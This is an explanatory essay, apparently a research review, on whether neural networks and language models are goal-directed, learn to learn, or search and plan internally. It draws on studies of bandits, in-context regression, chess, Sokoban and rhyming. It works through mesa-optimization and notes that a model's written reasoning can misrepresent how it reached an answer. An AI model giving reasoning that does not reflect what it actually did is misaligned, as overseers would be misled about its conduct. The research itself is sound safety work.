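Orseau and colleagues define agency relative to an observer, and they expect a system's classification to vary with the observer's knowledge and computing power. With unlimited computing power, the difference between agents and devices nearly disappears, because one possible device is a program that takes a goal and works out how to achieve it. Describing an agent as a device then adds at most the length of that program to the description. They consider penalizing devices for computing time, but if agents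 can still plan without a penalty, everything may start to look like an agent. They suggest balancing this with a heavier penalty on complicated goals.

The other two definitions depend less on how much the observer knows. Whether a person would change course if a road closed is a fact about the person, and an observer with a perfect model of their brain would predict the same change. The MEG score also doesn't fall as the observer learns more about the mechanism, because it always uses random guessing as the comparison. The result still depends on the observer, who has to choose the variables and decide whether to include the process that created the system. But two observers who make the same choices should get the same answer, even if one knows far more.

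For AI safety, this seems a better basis than prediction alone. A developer who fully understood a dangerous system would no longer need to attribute goals to it to predict its behavior, but the system would be just as dangerous.

### Testing language models

Developers usually tell a language model what goal to pursue, so researchers can ask how fully it pursues that goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their score is

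$$\text{GD} = \frac{\text{actual performance} - \text{random performance}}{\text{performance with full use of capabilities} - \text{random performance}}$$

where each performance is an average. Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random towers average 15 cm, the model's measuring skill would allow an average of 18 cm, and its towers average 17 cm. It scores 2/3. A model that measures less accurately, and could manage only 17 cm at best, would score 1 for the same towers. This separates effort from ability, which MEG doesn't do.

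To estimate what a model could achieve, Everitt and colleagues tested it separately on each part of the task, such as measuring one block or building a tower to order. They then simulated how well it would do if it performed as well on every part of the full task. There were four full tasks:

- Build the tallest two-block tower, using measurements with random errors of about 10%.
- Divide blocks of known height into two towers as nearly equal as possible.
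- Plan those two towers and also build them, with a 20% chance that each action is replaced by a random one and a 20% chance of a distracting passage from Wikipedia.
- Do all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with three, four or five blocks and 30 runs of each task. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and the results couldn't rule out that they were fully goal-directed on the tasks that required measuring.

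The models failed most clearly at measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers anyway. Longer conversations didn't explain most of the drop, because the Gemini models generally did better when the experimenters led them through the same steps in one conversation. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still performed well below its ability.

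The models ranked similarly across the four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the models and not just the task. But all four tasks involved stacking blocks, and newer models have since replaced all eight models tested. Everitt and colleagues also tried reasoning models but excluded them because they often made up the environment's replies.

A low score also doesn't show that a model lacks goals, because the test measures only the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained these models to keep answers short and finish promptly, so "build a fairly tall tower without taking too long" might predict their behaviour better than "build the tallest tower possible". A model that scores poorly on the stated goal could score highly on that one.

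*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) later tested how OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B moved through grids towards a goal square. The model chose the best move less often in larger grids and in grids with more walls, so its behaviour again depended on more than the stated goal. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference, so the goal predicted the model's behaviour in much the same way whichever direction it lay.

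Arghal and colleagues then added a locked door and a key. The model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In a third set of grids, with two equally short paths and a useless key on one of them, the model collected the key about two thirds of the time.

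"Reach the goal square" therefore predicts most of what the model does, and "reach the goal square, and pick up keys" predicts somewhat more. The second description could mean that the model puts some value on keys, or that it fetches them out of habit, because keys usually matter in games and stories. To apply the test that Kenton and colleagues propose, an experimenter could tell the model that picking up the key ends the game in failure, and see whether it still moves towards the key. If it stops, the key mattered only for its expected consequences. If it doesn't, the cause could be a habit or a separate goal, and Arghal and colleagues argue that behaviour alone can't settle questions like this. They therefore also examined the model's internal activations, and decoded from them a rough map of the grid that included the model's own position and the goal.

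## Does learning to learn count as optimization?

Kenton and colleagues say that most policies trained by reinforcement learning won't adapt once their weights are fixed. Some networks, though, get better at an unfamiliar task while they work on it, without any change to their weights. Machine learning researchers call the training that produces such a network meta-learning. The broadest reading of "mesa-optimizer" includes any trained model that learns while it runs, even if it doesn't meet the search definition. *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* uses a separate name, mesa-learning, for cases where developers only wanted a system to learn and it ended up learning to learn.

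### How a network learns with fixed weights

The usual test is the bandit problem, named after "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. Demski's gambler faces this problem at a row of slot machines, and has to divide a limited number of pulls between trying out the machines and playing the one that looks best.

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained a small network on 20,000 of these problems. Each had two machines with their own random payout probabilities, and the network got 100 pulls. It was a recurrent network, which means that it carries a list of numbers, its internal state, from one step to the next. In symbols,

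$$h_t = g_W(h_{t-1},\, a_{t-1},\, r_{t-1}), \qquad a_t \sim \pi_W(h_t)$$

where h is the internal state, a is the machine the network chooses, r is the reward and W is the list of weights. (The network also received the number of the current pull.) Training adjusts W slowly, over thousands of problems, to raise the total reward. The state h changes at every pull and resets when a new pair of machines arrives. After training, the experimenters froze W, so only h could change.

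That is enough for the network to learn. Suppose the left machine has paid out on three of four pulls and the right machine on one of three. If a player started out thinking all payout probabilities were equally likely, the standard formula adds one imaginary win and one imaginary loss to each machine's tally, which gives estimates of 4/6 for the left machine and 2/5 for the right. The network has to keep the tallies, or something equivalent, in h because they differ for every pair of machines, but W can hold the formula, which is always the same.

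With frozen weights, the network lost less reward to bad choices than two standard bandit algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB, but more than the Gittins index method, which is optimal for this problem. These results average the best five of 100 training configurations, so a typical run may have done worse. Without reward as an input, the network did no better than chance.

What the network learns depends on the problems it trains on. In another version of the experiment, the two payout probabilities always added up to 1, so a loss on the left machine was evidence that the right one had a higher payout probability. Networks trained on these linked machines came close to the Gittins method and beat networks trained on unrelated machines. But they did worse than those networks when the machines were unrelated, presumably because they still treated a loss on one machine as evidence about the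 other.

A harder version had eleven machines and only five pulls. One of the first ten machines paid 5 per pull and the other nine paid 1. The eleventh paid at most 1, but the amount identified the good machine: 0.2 meant machine 2 and 0.7 meant machine 7. On the first pull, the eleventh machine pays 0.55 on average, and a random choice among the others pays 1.4. But over all five pulls, a player who starts with the eleventh can expect 20.55, while one who tries the other ten until they find the good one can expect 11. The trained network pulled the eleventh machine once and then went straight to the good one.

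The network also adjusted how fast it learned. A simple learner updates its estimate V of a machine's value after each reward r by the rule

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(r - V)$$

where α is the learning rate. After a reward of 1, an estimate of 0.5 rises to 0.55 if α is 0.1 and to 0.75 if α is 0.5. Wang and colleagues let the odds change during an episode, slowly in some episodes and quickly in others. When they fitted this rule to the network's choices, the best-fitting α was higher in the fast-changing episodes. The learning rate of the training algorithm was zero throughout, because training had ended.

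Duan and colleagues published a very similar method at about the same time. *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that they called it RL² because one reinforcement learning algorithm learns another. They mostly used problems with little shared structure, such as unrelated bandits and random mazes, while Wang and colleagues wanted structure that the network could exploit. According to *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020), on simple tasks both groups' networks did almost as well as algorithms that are optimal in the long run, but complex tasks remained a problem. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) adds that, in theory, such a network approximates the best possible policy for the range of tasks it trains on if it is flexible enough and training finds the best weights.

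### The 2020 debate

This research became disputed in AI safety after Scholl (2020), in *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning algorithms*, summarized an interview with Botvinick, one of Wang's co-authors and DeepMind's director of neuroscience research. According to Scholl, the researchers had not set out to build a network that learns to learn, and were surprised to get one. They concluded that a system will learn to learn if it has memory, a reinforcement learning algorithm trains its weights, and the training tasks resemble one another. They also suggested that the brain works this way, with dopamine signals training a second learning algorithm in the prefrontal cortex.

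Scholl called this a relatively clear example of mesa-optimization and took it as tentative evidence that training strongly tends to produce mesa-optimizers. He found that alarming, but noted that if human brains work this way, it doesn't regularly cause catastrophic failures in people.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that nobody should change their mind because of this result. The best way to play a bandit depends on the rewards from earlier pulls, so any policy that plays well must respond to its history. Reinforcement learning often finds good policies for simple problems, so one would expect what Wang and colleagues found. Shah compared the network to a Pong-playing program that checks where the ball is before moving the paddle. He was willing to say the network had learned a learning algorithm, but he thought "conditioning on observations" was also a fair description.

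Shah then asked what people meant by the likelihood of mesa-optimization. If they meant the chance that a network's weights encode a search, he thought the bandit results were almost no evidence, because they only showed good behaviour, which a network can produce without searching. If they meant the chance that a policy will learn without gradient descent, he couldn't see how an intelligent policy could not do this.

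Scholl answered that Wang and colleagues had tested whether the network looks ahead. In their experiment, the first of two actions leads to room A three quarters of the time and to room B otherwise, and the second action does the reverse. One room gives a reward much more often than the other. Suppose the network takes the second action, lands in room A by luck and gets a reward. A learner that simply repeats whatever worked will take the second action again. A planner will switch to the first action, which is more likely to lead to room A, and the network behaved this way.

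However, a simple rule would produce the same behaviour: "if room A just gave a reward, take the first action; if room B just gave a reward, take the second". The rule links a room and its reward directly to an action, so following it doesn't require working out where the actions lead. Wang and colleagues themselves suspected that their network worked something like this, so the experiment doesn't give Scholl the evidence of search he wanted.

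Another commenter thought the network might need only a crude habit, such as usually picking whichever machine had paid best recently. Someone replied that researchers in this field think these networks track the statistics an ideal player would need, which is much more than remembering a winner. The eleven-machine experiment supports that reply, because a habit of repeating winners would never lead the network to start with the machine that pays least. But pulling machine 11 and then the machine it identifies isn't a search either. The network had trained on thousands of episodes in which machine 11 always played this role, so it didn't have to discover this strategy during the test.

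Hubinger agreed with Shah that the results don't reveal internal structure and so are not really evidence about mesa-optimization in his sense. This puzzled Scholl, because Hubinger and colleagues had described this kind of work as the closest existing research had come to producing mesa-optimizers. The two positions are compatible. A network that adapts quickly to new tasks is a sensible place to look for internal search, but researchers would still have to examine the network to know whether it searches.

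Shah's argument also counts against the broadest reading. If any policy that learns while it runs is a mesa-optimizer, then almost any highly capable policy will be one, and the word adds little to "capable". The broad reading does draw attention to a practical problem that another participant raised. A developer may judge a system safe because it lacks some ability in tests, but if the system can learn after deployment, it may acquire that ability later without any change to its weights.

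### Why would training build a second learner?

According to Hubinger, one learning algorithm can produce another, wasteful as that seems, because the training algorithm can respond to an action only after the network has taken it. If acting well requires working something out first, the network has to do that itself.

A critic replied that he would still expect a learner to appear inside the network even if the training algorithm updated the weights after every pull. He thought the better explanation was that small changes to weights are a poor way to track what happened in the last few minutes. The network's internal state can switch from "the left machine looks better" to "the right machine looks better" in one step, while gradient descent may need many steps to make the same change.

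Specialization probably matters too. A general training algorithm has to work for bandits, robots and video games, but the learner it produces only has to handle tasks like those in training. The network with linked machines, for example, learns about both machines from each pull. This specialization is also why it did poorly when the machines were no longer linked.

### Separating search, control and learning

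Demski wrote "Mesa-Search vs Mesa-Control" in response to Scholl's post. He had taken the bandit results as significant evidence that mesa-optimizers are common, then decided after Shah's criticism that they were only a small amount of evidence. The distinctions he drew are still useful. A mesa-searcher meets the search definition. A mesa-controller steers effectively towards an objective by any method, including thermostat-like rules. A mesa-learner keeps learning after training ends. One network can be all three, but evidence for one isn't automatically evidence for the others. The bandit networks steer towards reward and adapt to new machines, so they are controllers and, at least loosely, learners, but nothing in their behaviour shows that they are searchers.

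Demski also doubted whether "learner" was always the right word, and used weather forecasts to explain why. In a simple version of his example, a forecaster trains on many towns. In half of them it rains on 80% of days, and in the other half on 20%. In a new town, the best forecast before any observations is a 50% chance of rain. After one rainy day it is 68%, after two it is 76% and after three it is 79%. If the town is rainy, the forecasts keep improving even though the forecaster's formula never changes. Training had already covered both kinds of town, so the forecaster only had to work out which kind this one was.

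Participants in the debate called this task location, as opposed to task learning, in which a system acquires a new ability. Demski thought the difference mattered for safety, because training tightly constrains a system that only locates tasks, while one that learns new tasks could come to do things its developers never saw. He also thought the boundary was very fuzzy. If the towns have a thousand different climates, some with repeating patterns and some that drift over time, a good forecaster starts to look like a general-purpose learning algorithm. Shah expected a smooth range from task location to task learning, and pointed out that even human reasoning could be described as a very good model of what follows from what.

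To test another point in this range, an experimenter could change the code in the eleven-machine task so that 0.2 meant machine 3 instead of machine 2, without retraining the network. A network that had only learned the old rule would go to the wrong machine every time. If the experimenter stopped resetting the network's state and it could learn the new code over several episodes, it would have an ability that the original results don't show.

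### A gradient step inside a transformer

Language models raised the same issue on a larger scale. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could often do a task when given a few examples in its prompt, an ability called in-context learning. GPT-3 is a transformer, a type of network with no recurrent state, so at every step it works from the text so far, including the examples. Demski saw no reason to treat in-context learning differently from the bandit results, since both systems improve with experience while their weights stay the same.

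Linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, shows how a transformer could do this. Suppose the prompt contains pairs of numbers $(x_i, y_i)$ and then a new input $x_q$, and the network has to predict the matching output. One method is to assume that y = wx and use gradient descent to reduce the squared error on the examples:

$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (y_i - w x_i)^2$$

Starting from w = 0, one step of size η gives $w = \eta\sum_i y_i x_i$, so the prediction is

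$$w x_q = \eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i x_q)$$

An attention layer, the main component of a transformer, can compute exactly this sum. The layer compares the current item with each earlier item and adds up information from the earlier items, giving more weight to those that match better. Here $x_i x_q$ is the match and $y_i$ is the information. (This leaves out softmax, a step in ordinary attention that makes the weights positive and scales them to add up to 1.)

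Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), so the right value of w is 2, and the new input is 3. With η = 0.1, the layer outputs 0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 3. One gradient step takes w from 0 to 1, which also predicts 3. The right answer is 6, so the network needs more steps. It can subtract its current predictions from the examples' outputs, which leaves errors of 1 and 2. A second layer can apply the same operation to those errors and add 0.1 × (1 × 3 + 2 × 6) = 1.5, which brings the prediction to 4.5. A third layer brings it to 5.25. Each layer changes the prediction by the same amount as one gradient step, which halves the remaining error.

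Von Oswald and colleagues described this correspondence in 2022 and found that small attention networks trained on regression problems came close to it. In 2023 they extended the idea to small transformers trained to predict the next item in a sequence, and called what these networks learned mesa-optimization. A few steps of gradient descent fit inside one pass through a network with enough layers, which bears on Millidge's doubt that a search could fit there.

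It is less clear whether these layers optimize. No weight called w changes, and no layer has to calculate L, just as the program that approaches 1/√x never computes its error. The first layer's sum can also be described without gradient descent, as a combination of the known outputs weighted by how well their inputs match the new one. Gradient descent becomes a more useful description when later layers correct the errors left by earlier ones, because it then explains why the predictions improve from layer to layer.

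### Do large language models learn this way?

An attention layer can carry out a gradient step, but this doesn't show that a language model's layers do. The small networks trained almost entirely on linear regression problems, while language models train on many kinds of text, most of which isn't a list of examples followed by a question.

One way to test the idea is to change the order of the examples. The sum above is the same whichever example comes first, so the output of a network that takes such steps shouldn't depend on the order. Shen and colleagues objected in 2023 that in real language models the order affects in-context learning differently from how it affects gradient descent. They also argued that the weights in the theoretical constructions don't look like those of real models. The order test counts against the simple version of the idea, but it doesn't rule out every version,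 because gradient descent that handles one example at a time can also depend on order. Anyone who proposes a more complicated version needs to show that it predicts the model's answers better than other explanations do.

Task location is one such explanation. Demski discusses the argument that GPT-3 probably doesn't learn arithmetic from a few sums in its prompt, because training has already taught it some arithmetic and the sums only indicate that arithmetic comes next. The two explanations make different predictions when the examples are wrong. If every answer in the prompt is one too high, a model that fits the examples should add one to its own answer, whereas a model that uses them only to recognize addition should give the correct answer. A model might also do some of each, depending on the task and the number of examples.

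### Fitting a prompt and acting on the world

Even if a language model does run gradient descent inside a single pass, the objective of that descent is to fit the examples in the prompt. In the regression network, a better fit changes the predicted number from 3 to 4.5. Like Skalse's solver, the network optimizes without steering anything. It doesn't compare ways of affecting anything outside the prompt, and changing the world to make its prediction come true wouldn't improve its fit to the examples.

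The eleven-machine network, by contrast, gives up reward on its first pull to get more later. Its actions therefore depend on where they lead over the whole episode, at least in the sense that training selected them for it. But a fixed rule could produce those actions, and nobody has shown that the network minimizes an error or compares plans when it chooses. This network is more relevant to the worry that AI systems will steer events towards bad outcomes, even though there is a stronger case that the regression network contains an optimization algorithm.

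The bandit network also shows how a learner's objective can differ from the one used in training. During training, the input that reports the reward was always accurate, just as every door in the maze example was red. Once the weights are frozen, the real reward can affect the network only through that input. If an experimenter made the input show a win whenever the network pulled the left machine, the network should learn to pull that machine, even if it never paid out.

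Demski thought it was a mistake to assume that learning is harmless inside a text predictor but not inside a reinforcement learner. A language-model agent illustrates his point. Its prompt fills up with its own actions and their results, the same kind of information that Wang and colleagues gave their network. If a tool fails three times, the agent may switch to another without any change to its weights. That makes it a learner in the broad sense, and its choices affect the world. It could be predicting what a sensible agent would do next, following a rule about failed tools, or comparing the likely results of several actions. The agent's record of the task would look the same in all three cases.

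## Do trained neural networks search or plan internally?

Researchers can investigate whether a network compares options or follows learned rules by reasoning about what kind of network is likely to result from training, or by examining the internals of trained networks and altering what they find.

### What training might favour

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues argue in *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* that whether a trained network searches internally depends partly on its task. Tic-tac-toe needs no search, because a few simple rules are enough to play it perfectly. Chess has far too many positions for a network to learn a move for each one during training, but a network that searches can work out a move in a new position.

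They illustrate this with a simple model. Suppose training can supply P bits of optimization in total, and the task comes in N versions that each need a different policy. If training spends everything on rules of thumb, each version gets P/N bits. Training could instead spend f(x) bits on building a search that contributes x bits every time it runs. Each version then gets

$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

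For example, let P be 10,000, and suppose that a search contributing 50 bits costs 2,000 bits to build.

| Versions of the task | Bits per version, rules only | Bits per version, with search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 850 |
| 100 | 100 | 130 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 58 |

Search is worth building once there are more than 40 versions, because training only has to build it once and every version benefits. But the model assumes that nothing learned for one version helps with another. In chess, a rule such as "protect the queen" helps in most positions, so rules of thumb are more useful than the table suggests. Hubinger and colleagues themselves call many of the model's assumptions questionable.

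Their other main argument is that search is compact. A list of every turn in a long maze takes up more space than a general method for finding paths. If training strongly favours short programs, it might produce a general maze-solver even when the training data contains only one maze.

Hubinger and colleagues also give reasons why training might not produce search. Gradient descent changes the weights a little at a time, and a partial search algorithm may be no better than none, so training might never reach a complete one. Search also takes time to run, so a limit on running time favours answers worked out in advance. A network with memory is better able to search because it can store intermediate results. If engineers build a search around the network, the network gains less from learning its own.

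One critic thought search would take too much computation, because a network has a limited amount for each output, and listing possible actions and predicting their consequences uses it up quickly. Wentworth replied that this describes only brute-force search. He uses "general-purpose search" to mean any method that takes a problem from a broad class and returns a good solution. Such a method can use shortcuts that work on many different problems. People working on a hard problem, for example, spend most of their time on subproblems and analogies, and very little on testing complete solutions.

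The critic answered that this kind of reasoning isn't much like search. Gradient descent may evaluate millions of candidates before it returns an answer, while a person might evaluate a few dozen. At the extreme, the standard method for solving linear equations calculates the answer without trying any candidates. Another participant thought Wentworth's description would include a lookup table, and Wentworth replied that it excludes methods that work on only a few problems.

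Wentworth's reply answers the efficiency point, but it also changes what researchers need to look for. A network could have a general method for solving problems without ever scoring a list of candidates, which the search definition requires. A network that searches through chess moves, meanwhile, may have no method that works on other problems.

### Looking ahead in chess

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues suspected that a simple network would have to learn something like a tree search to play chess well. Networks now play strong chess without an external tree search, so researchers can check what the networks learned.

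*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network from Leela Chess Zero without the engine's tree search, using about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves but a weaker one doesn't. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black must take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4.

For each square of the board, the network computes a list of numbers called activations. If it looks ahead in this puzzle, its activations for h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move. Jenner and colleagues tested this with activation patching. They ran the network on a slightly altered board, then copied the activations for a single square from that run into a run on the original board. In one of the later layers, patching the square of the follow-up move (h4 in the example) reduced the odds of the right first move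 by an average amount that would lower a 50% probability to 13%. Patching the most influential other square, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, would on average have lowered it only to about 37%.

Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads information from activations, to identify the square of the follow-up move. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a copy of the network with random weights. They then tested whether the network computes the effects of the follow-up move. Some of its components pass information between squares that are a knight's move apart, and others do the same for bishop and rook moves. When the researchers stopped the components for the relevant piece from reading the follow-up square, the odds of the right move fell sharply in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the components for other pieces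 had little effect.

These results are strong evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the current one. But Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle. They didn't test whether the network compares several lines, which they would call search.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested this using 609 puzzles in which the same network gave about even odds to two good first moves. Interfering with the follow-up square in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line, as we would expect if it weighs the two against each other. Cruz also found weak signs of look-ahead to the seventh move, counting both players' moves, but couldn't rule out sophisticated pattern matching. Even if the network does compare two lines, that is a very small search next to the hundreds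 or thousands of steps a chess engine takes.

How the network scores the lines is less clear. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would play if its later layers contributed nothing. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the right move but the network finally played another, usually a quieter move instead of a sacrifice or an attack. The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found still worked in these puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues pushed the activations away from safe play, the network solved 71.7% of them.

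The network has a second output that estimates the chance of winning from a position. In 97.0% of these puzzles, the estimate was higher after the right move than after the move the network chose. Each estimate requires a separate run of the network on the new position, so the estimates weren't available when it chose. Still, the network isn't simply looking ahead and picking the line with the best chance of winning. Perhaps it scores lines by a standard that favors safety, or a rule of thumb overrides the search at the end. Filan's badly written maze program raised the same problem of telling a strange objective from a faulty search.

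### Building a plan in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets on a grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by reinforcement learning. Its designers gave it no planning algorithm or model of the game, but it has a memory and does three rounds of computation before each move.

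Using probes, they could read from the activations for each square whether a box would leave that square later and in which direction. Together, these predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. To find out whether the routes guide the network's behaviour, Bush and colleagues made levels with a short route and a long one. Then they changed the activations so that the network represented the short route as unused and the long one as the way to go. As a control, they made changes of similar size using probes with random weights. These are the success rates in the network's last layer:

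| Route they tried to change | Using trained probes | Using random probes |
|---|---|---|
| The player's | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The plans also improved when the network had more time. Bush and colleagues made it stand still for five moves at the start of a level, and during that time the routes they read from it became better predictions of what it later did. In some examples, the network seemed to start with a direct route, find that route blocked and switch to a longer one. These examples suggest that it evaluates its plans, but they are only illustrations.

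In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in a similar network. The network builds paths one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. When a path hits an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase the last few steps, so another path can develop. If two paths conflict, the one with stronger activations suppresses the other.

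The network stores these paths in 59 of its channels, each of which holds one number for every square. When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what those channels had stored from earlier moves, the share of levels the network solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing 37 channels that don't hold paths reduced that share by 10.5%, while erasing a random 37 of the path channels reduced it by 41.3%. When they made the weights that extend paths 1.4 times as strong, the network could then solve a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 grids.

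Of all the networks in these experiments, the Sokoban players come closest to meeting the search definition. They represent future steps and build alternative paths that compete with each other. They also have memory and a wide variety of levels to solve, both of which Hubinger and colleagues expected to encourage search. The targets influence the search because paths grow backwards from them, and the strength of a path helps determine whether it survives, but it is unclear whether this amounts to scoring paths on a represented objective. The case would be stronger if changing which square the network represents as a target made it build an efficient route to the new square.

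### Planning a rhyme

Language models write one word, or part of a word, at a time. To write a good rhyming couplet, it helps to choose the last word early and then write a line that leads up to it. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. According to *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026), when given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line about a starving rabbit. Before it wrote any of that line, its activations at the end of the first already contained a component for "rabbit". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed that component, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. When they inserted a component for "green", the model ended the line with that word even though it doesn't rhyme.

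The whole line changed along with the last word, which suggests the model was writing towards a rhyme it had already selected. But the evidence comes from a few examples in one model, and outsiders can't repeat the experiment because the model's weights aren't public.

Maar and colleagues used a simpler method on 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They calculated the average difference in activations between lines that end in one rhyme and lines that end in another, then added this difference to the activations at the end of the first line. This changed the rhyme in the second line and some of the words before it. They conclude that this kind of planning is universal, even in small models.

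Two later results make that conclusion look too strong. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found that a probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest models of three families. They then replaced the activations at the line break with activations from a couplet with a different rhyme, a method called patching. Only Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme, in up to 63% of samples, based on just five pairs of prompts. In every other model they tested, including one with 70 billion parameters, patching at the line break had almost no effect, and only patching the last word of the first line changed the rhyme. If that word is "fright", those models seem to use it directly when they produce the rhyme. Patching it would then be much like editing the prompt, so a new rhyme in the second line doesn't show that the model had planned the old one.

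Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use a stricter definition of planning. A model's internal representation of a future word must cause it both to write that word and to choose earlier words that prepare for it. They tested Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an" because the next word is "accountant". Only the largest model chose "an" reliably, and suppressing its internal features for "accountant" made it less likely to do so. In cases where models had failed, amplifying such features made "an" more likely, while amplifying random features didn't help. These results meet the definition, but they show planning only one word ahead.

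They found much less evidence of planning in couplets. When they steered the larger models towards a new rhyme, the models produced it up to about 40% of the time, a fairly high rate given that they rhymed correctly only about 60% of the time without steering. But the steered models were just as likely to produce the new rhyme after the original second line as after the line they had written while being steered. The words leading up to the rhyme had therefore done little to prepare for it.

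A result from Maar and colleagues points the other way. They removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then asked each model to fill in the missing word. All the models restored the right rhyme more often than chance. However, the two lines are likely to share a topic. If the first line ends in "night", both are likely to be about darkness, which makes "light" a likely ending even without planning. Hanna and Ameisen's steering test is less open to this problem, so it seems to be better evidence about the models they studied.

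Predicting a future word from a model's activations is even weaker evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a probe could easily predict what comes next from a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, though counting in twos needs no plan. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) reports that the activations of two language models predicted their later outputs in a random-generation task, though accuracy fell steeply for outputs further ahead. On its own, this doesn't show that the models used the information.

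None of the rhyme experiments shows a search in the full sense. Claude could switch from "rabbit" to "habit", so it had more than one ending available, but the experiment doesn't show that it scored the two against an objective. The results for open models also don't show what much larger models do, since Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with size.

Whether a model plans may depend on how it was trained as well as on its size. During ordinary training on text, the model always continues from words that a human wrote, even where it would have chosen a worse word. It never has to finish a sentence that it started badly, so this training creates little pressure to plan. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs may create more pressure, because the model then has to continue from the words it chose earlier.

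### Searching in text

A language model that writes out its reasoning can search over many passes through the network, even if no single pass performs a search. Suppose someone asks it to seat eight guests so that no two rivals sit together. It writes down an arrangement, checks whether any rivals are neighbours, and tries others until one works. The arrangements are the candidates, and the number of rivals sitting together is the score. Writing also gives the network more computation and a form of memory, since each new word requires another pass and every pass can use the text so far. This weakens an earlier argument, cited by Maar and colleagues, that a system can't reason properly if it takes a fixed amount of time to produce each word.

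The software around a neural network can search too, as in Millidge's example of keeping the best of many answers. An agent that repairs code can make a change, run the tests, undo the change if more tests fail, and try something else.

Searches like these are much easier to see than those in the Sokoban networks. Each candidate, and any score the software calculates, has to exist as text or a file before the next step can use it, so a developer can save them and read them later. Inside a network, the candidates and scores are patterns among thousands of numbers, and researchers have to guess what a pattern might represent before they can test for it. Bush and colleagues could look for routes because Sokoban has boxes and targets on a grid, but nobody has a similar list of things to look for in a language model that is planning a week's work.

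A model's written reasoning can still misrepresent how it reached its answer. Maar and colleagues cite evidence that when experimenters bias a model towards a wrong answer, it often writes an explanation that justifies that answer. In those cases the answer shaped the reasoning, and any comparison of alternatives in the text may not have affected the result. A developer can check for this by editing the reasoning partway through. If changing which guests are rivals leaves the seating plan the same, the written search didn't determine the plan. Software that tests candidates and keeps the best one is easier to trust in this respect, because its code makes the selection.

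### Where does the system end?

An AI that relies on surrounding software to search may meet the search definition only if we count that software as part of the AI, as with the agent that sends its chess positions to an engine. Suppose the software around the code-repair agent requests ten versions of a repair from the network and keeps the one that fails the fewest tests. The search's objective is then a line of code that a developer wrote and can read, so finding it doesn't tell us whether training gave the network an objective of its own.

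Written reasoning is harder to classify because nobody programmed the search. Training produced a network that proposes and rejects options, but the options are stored in text outside the weights and activations. The Sokoban networks also run the same weights many times and store partial plans between runs, and nobody treats their memory as external. It would be odd to treat a language model's text differently just because people can read it, even if the network itself could be described as only predicting the next word. If the written options really do determine the answer, the case for calling a model that searches in its own text a mesa-optimizer is as strong as the case for the Sokoban networks.

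The boundary also affects what a safety check can find. A company might examine a network's internals, find no sign of search and release it. A customer could then add a loop that generates plans, a script that scores them and permission to carry out the highest-scoring one. The network's weights would be unchanged, but the customer would be running an optimizer.

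## Does more optimization power mean more danger?

Suppose the customer who added a planning loop to a harmless network runs a call centre, and the script scores each plan by how short it would make the average call. If the script compares a few plans, it might choose better staff training, which shortens calls by solving problems sooner. If it compares millions, it might choose to hang up on everyone after ten seconds. The objective is equally wrong in both cases, but only the stronger search does any harm. Many arguments about AI risk generalize from cases like this one to the claim that if a system's objective differs even slightly from what people want, optimizing it harder makes the result worse.

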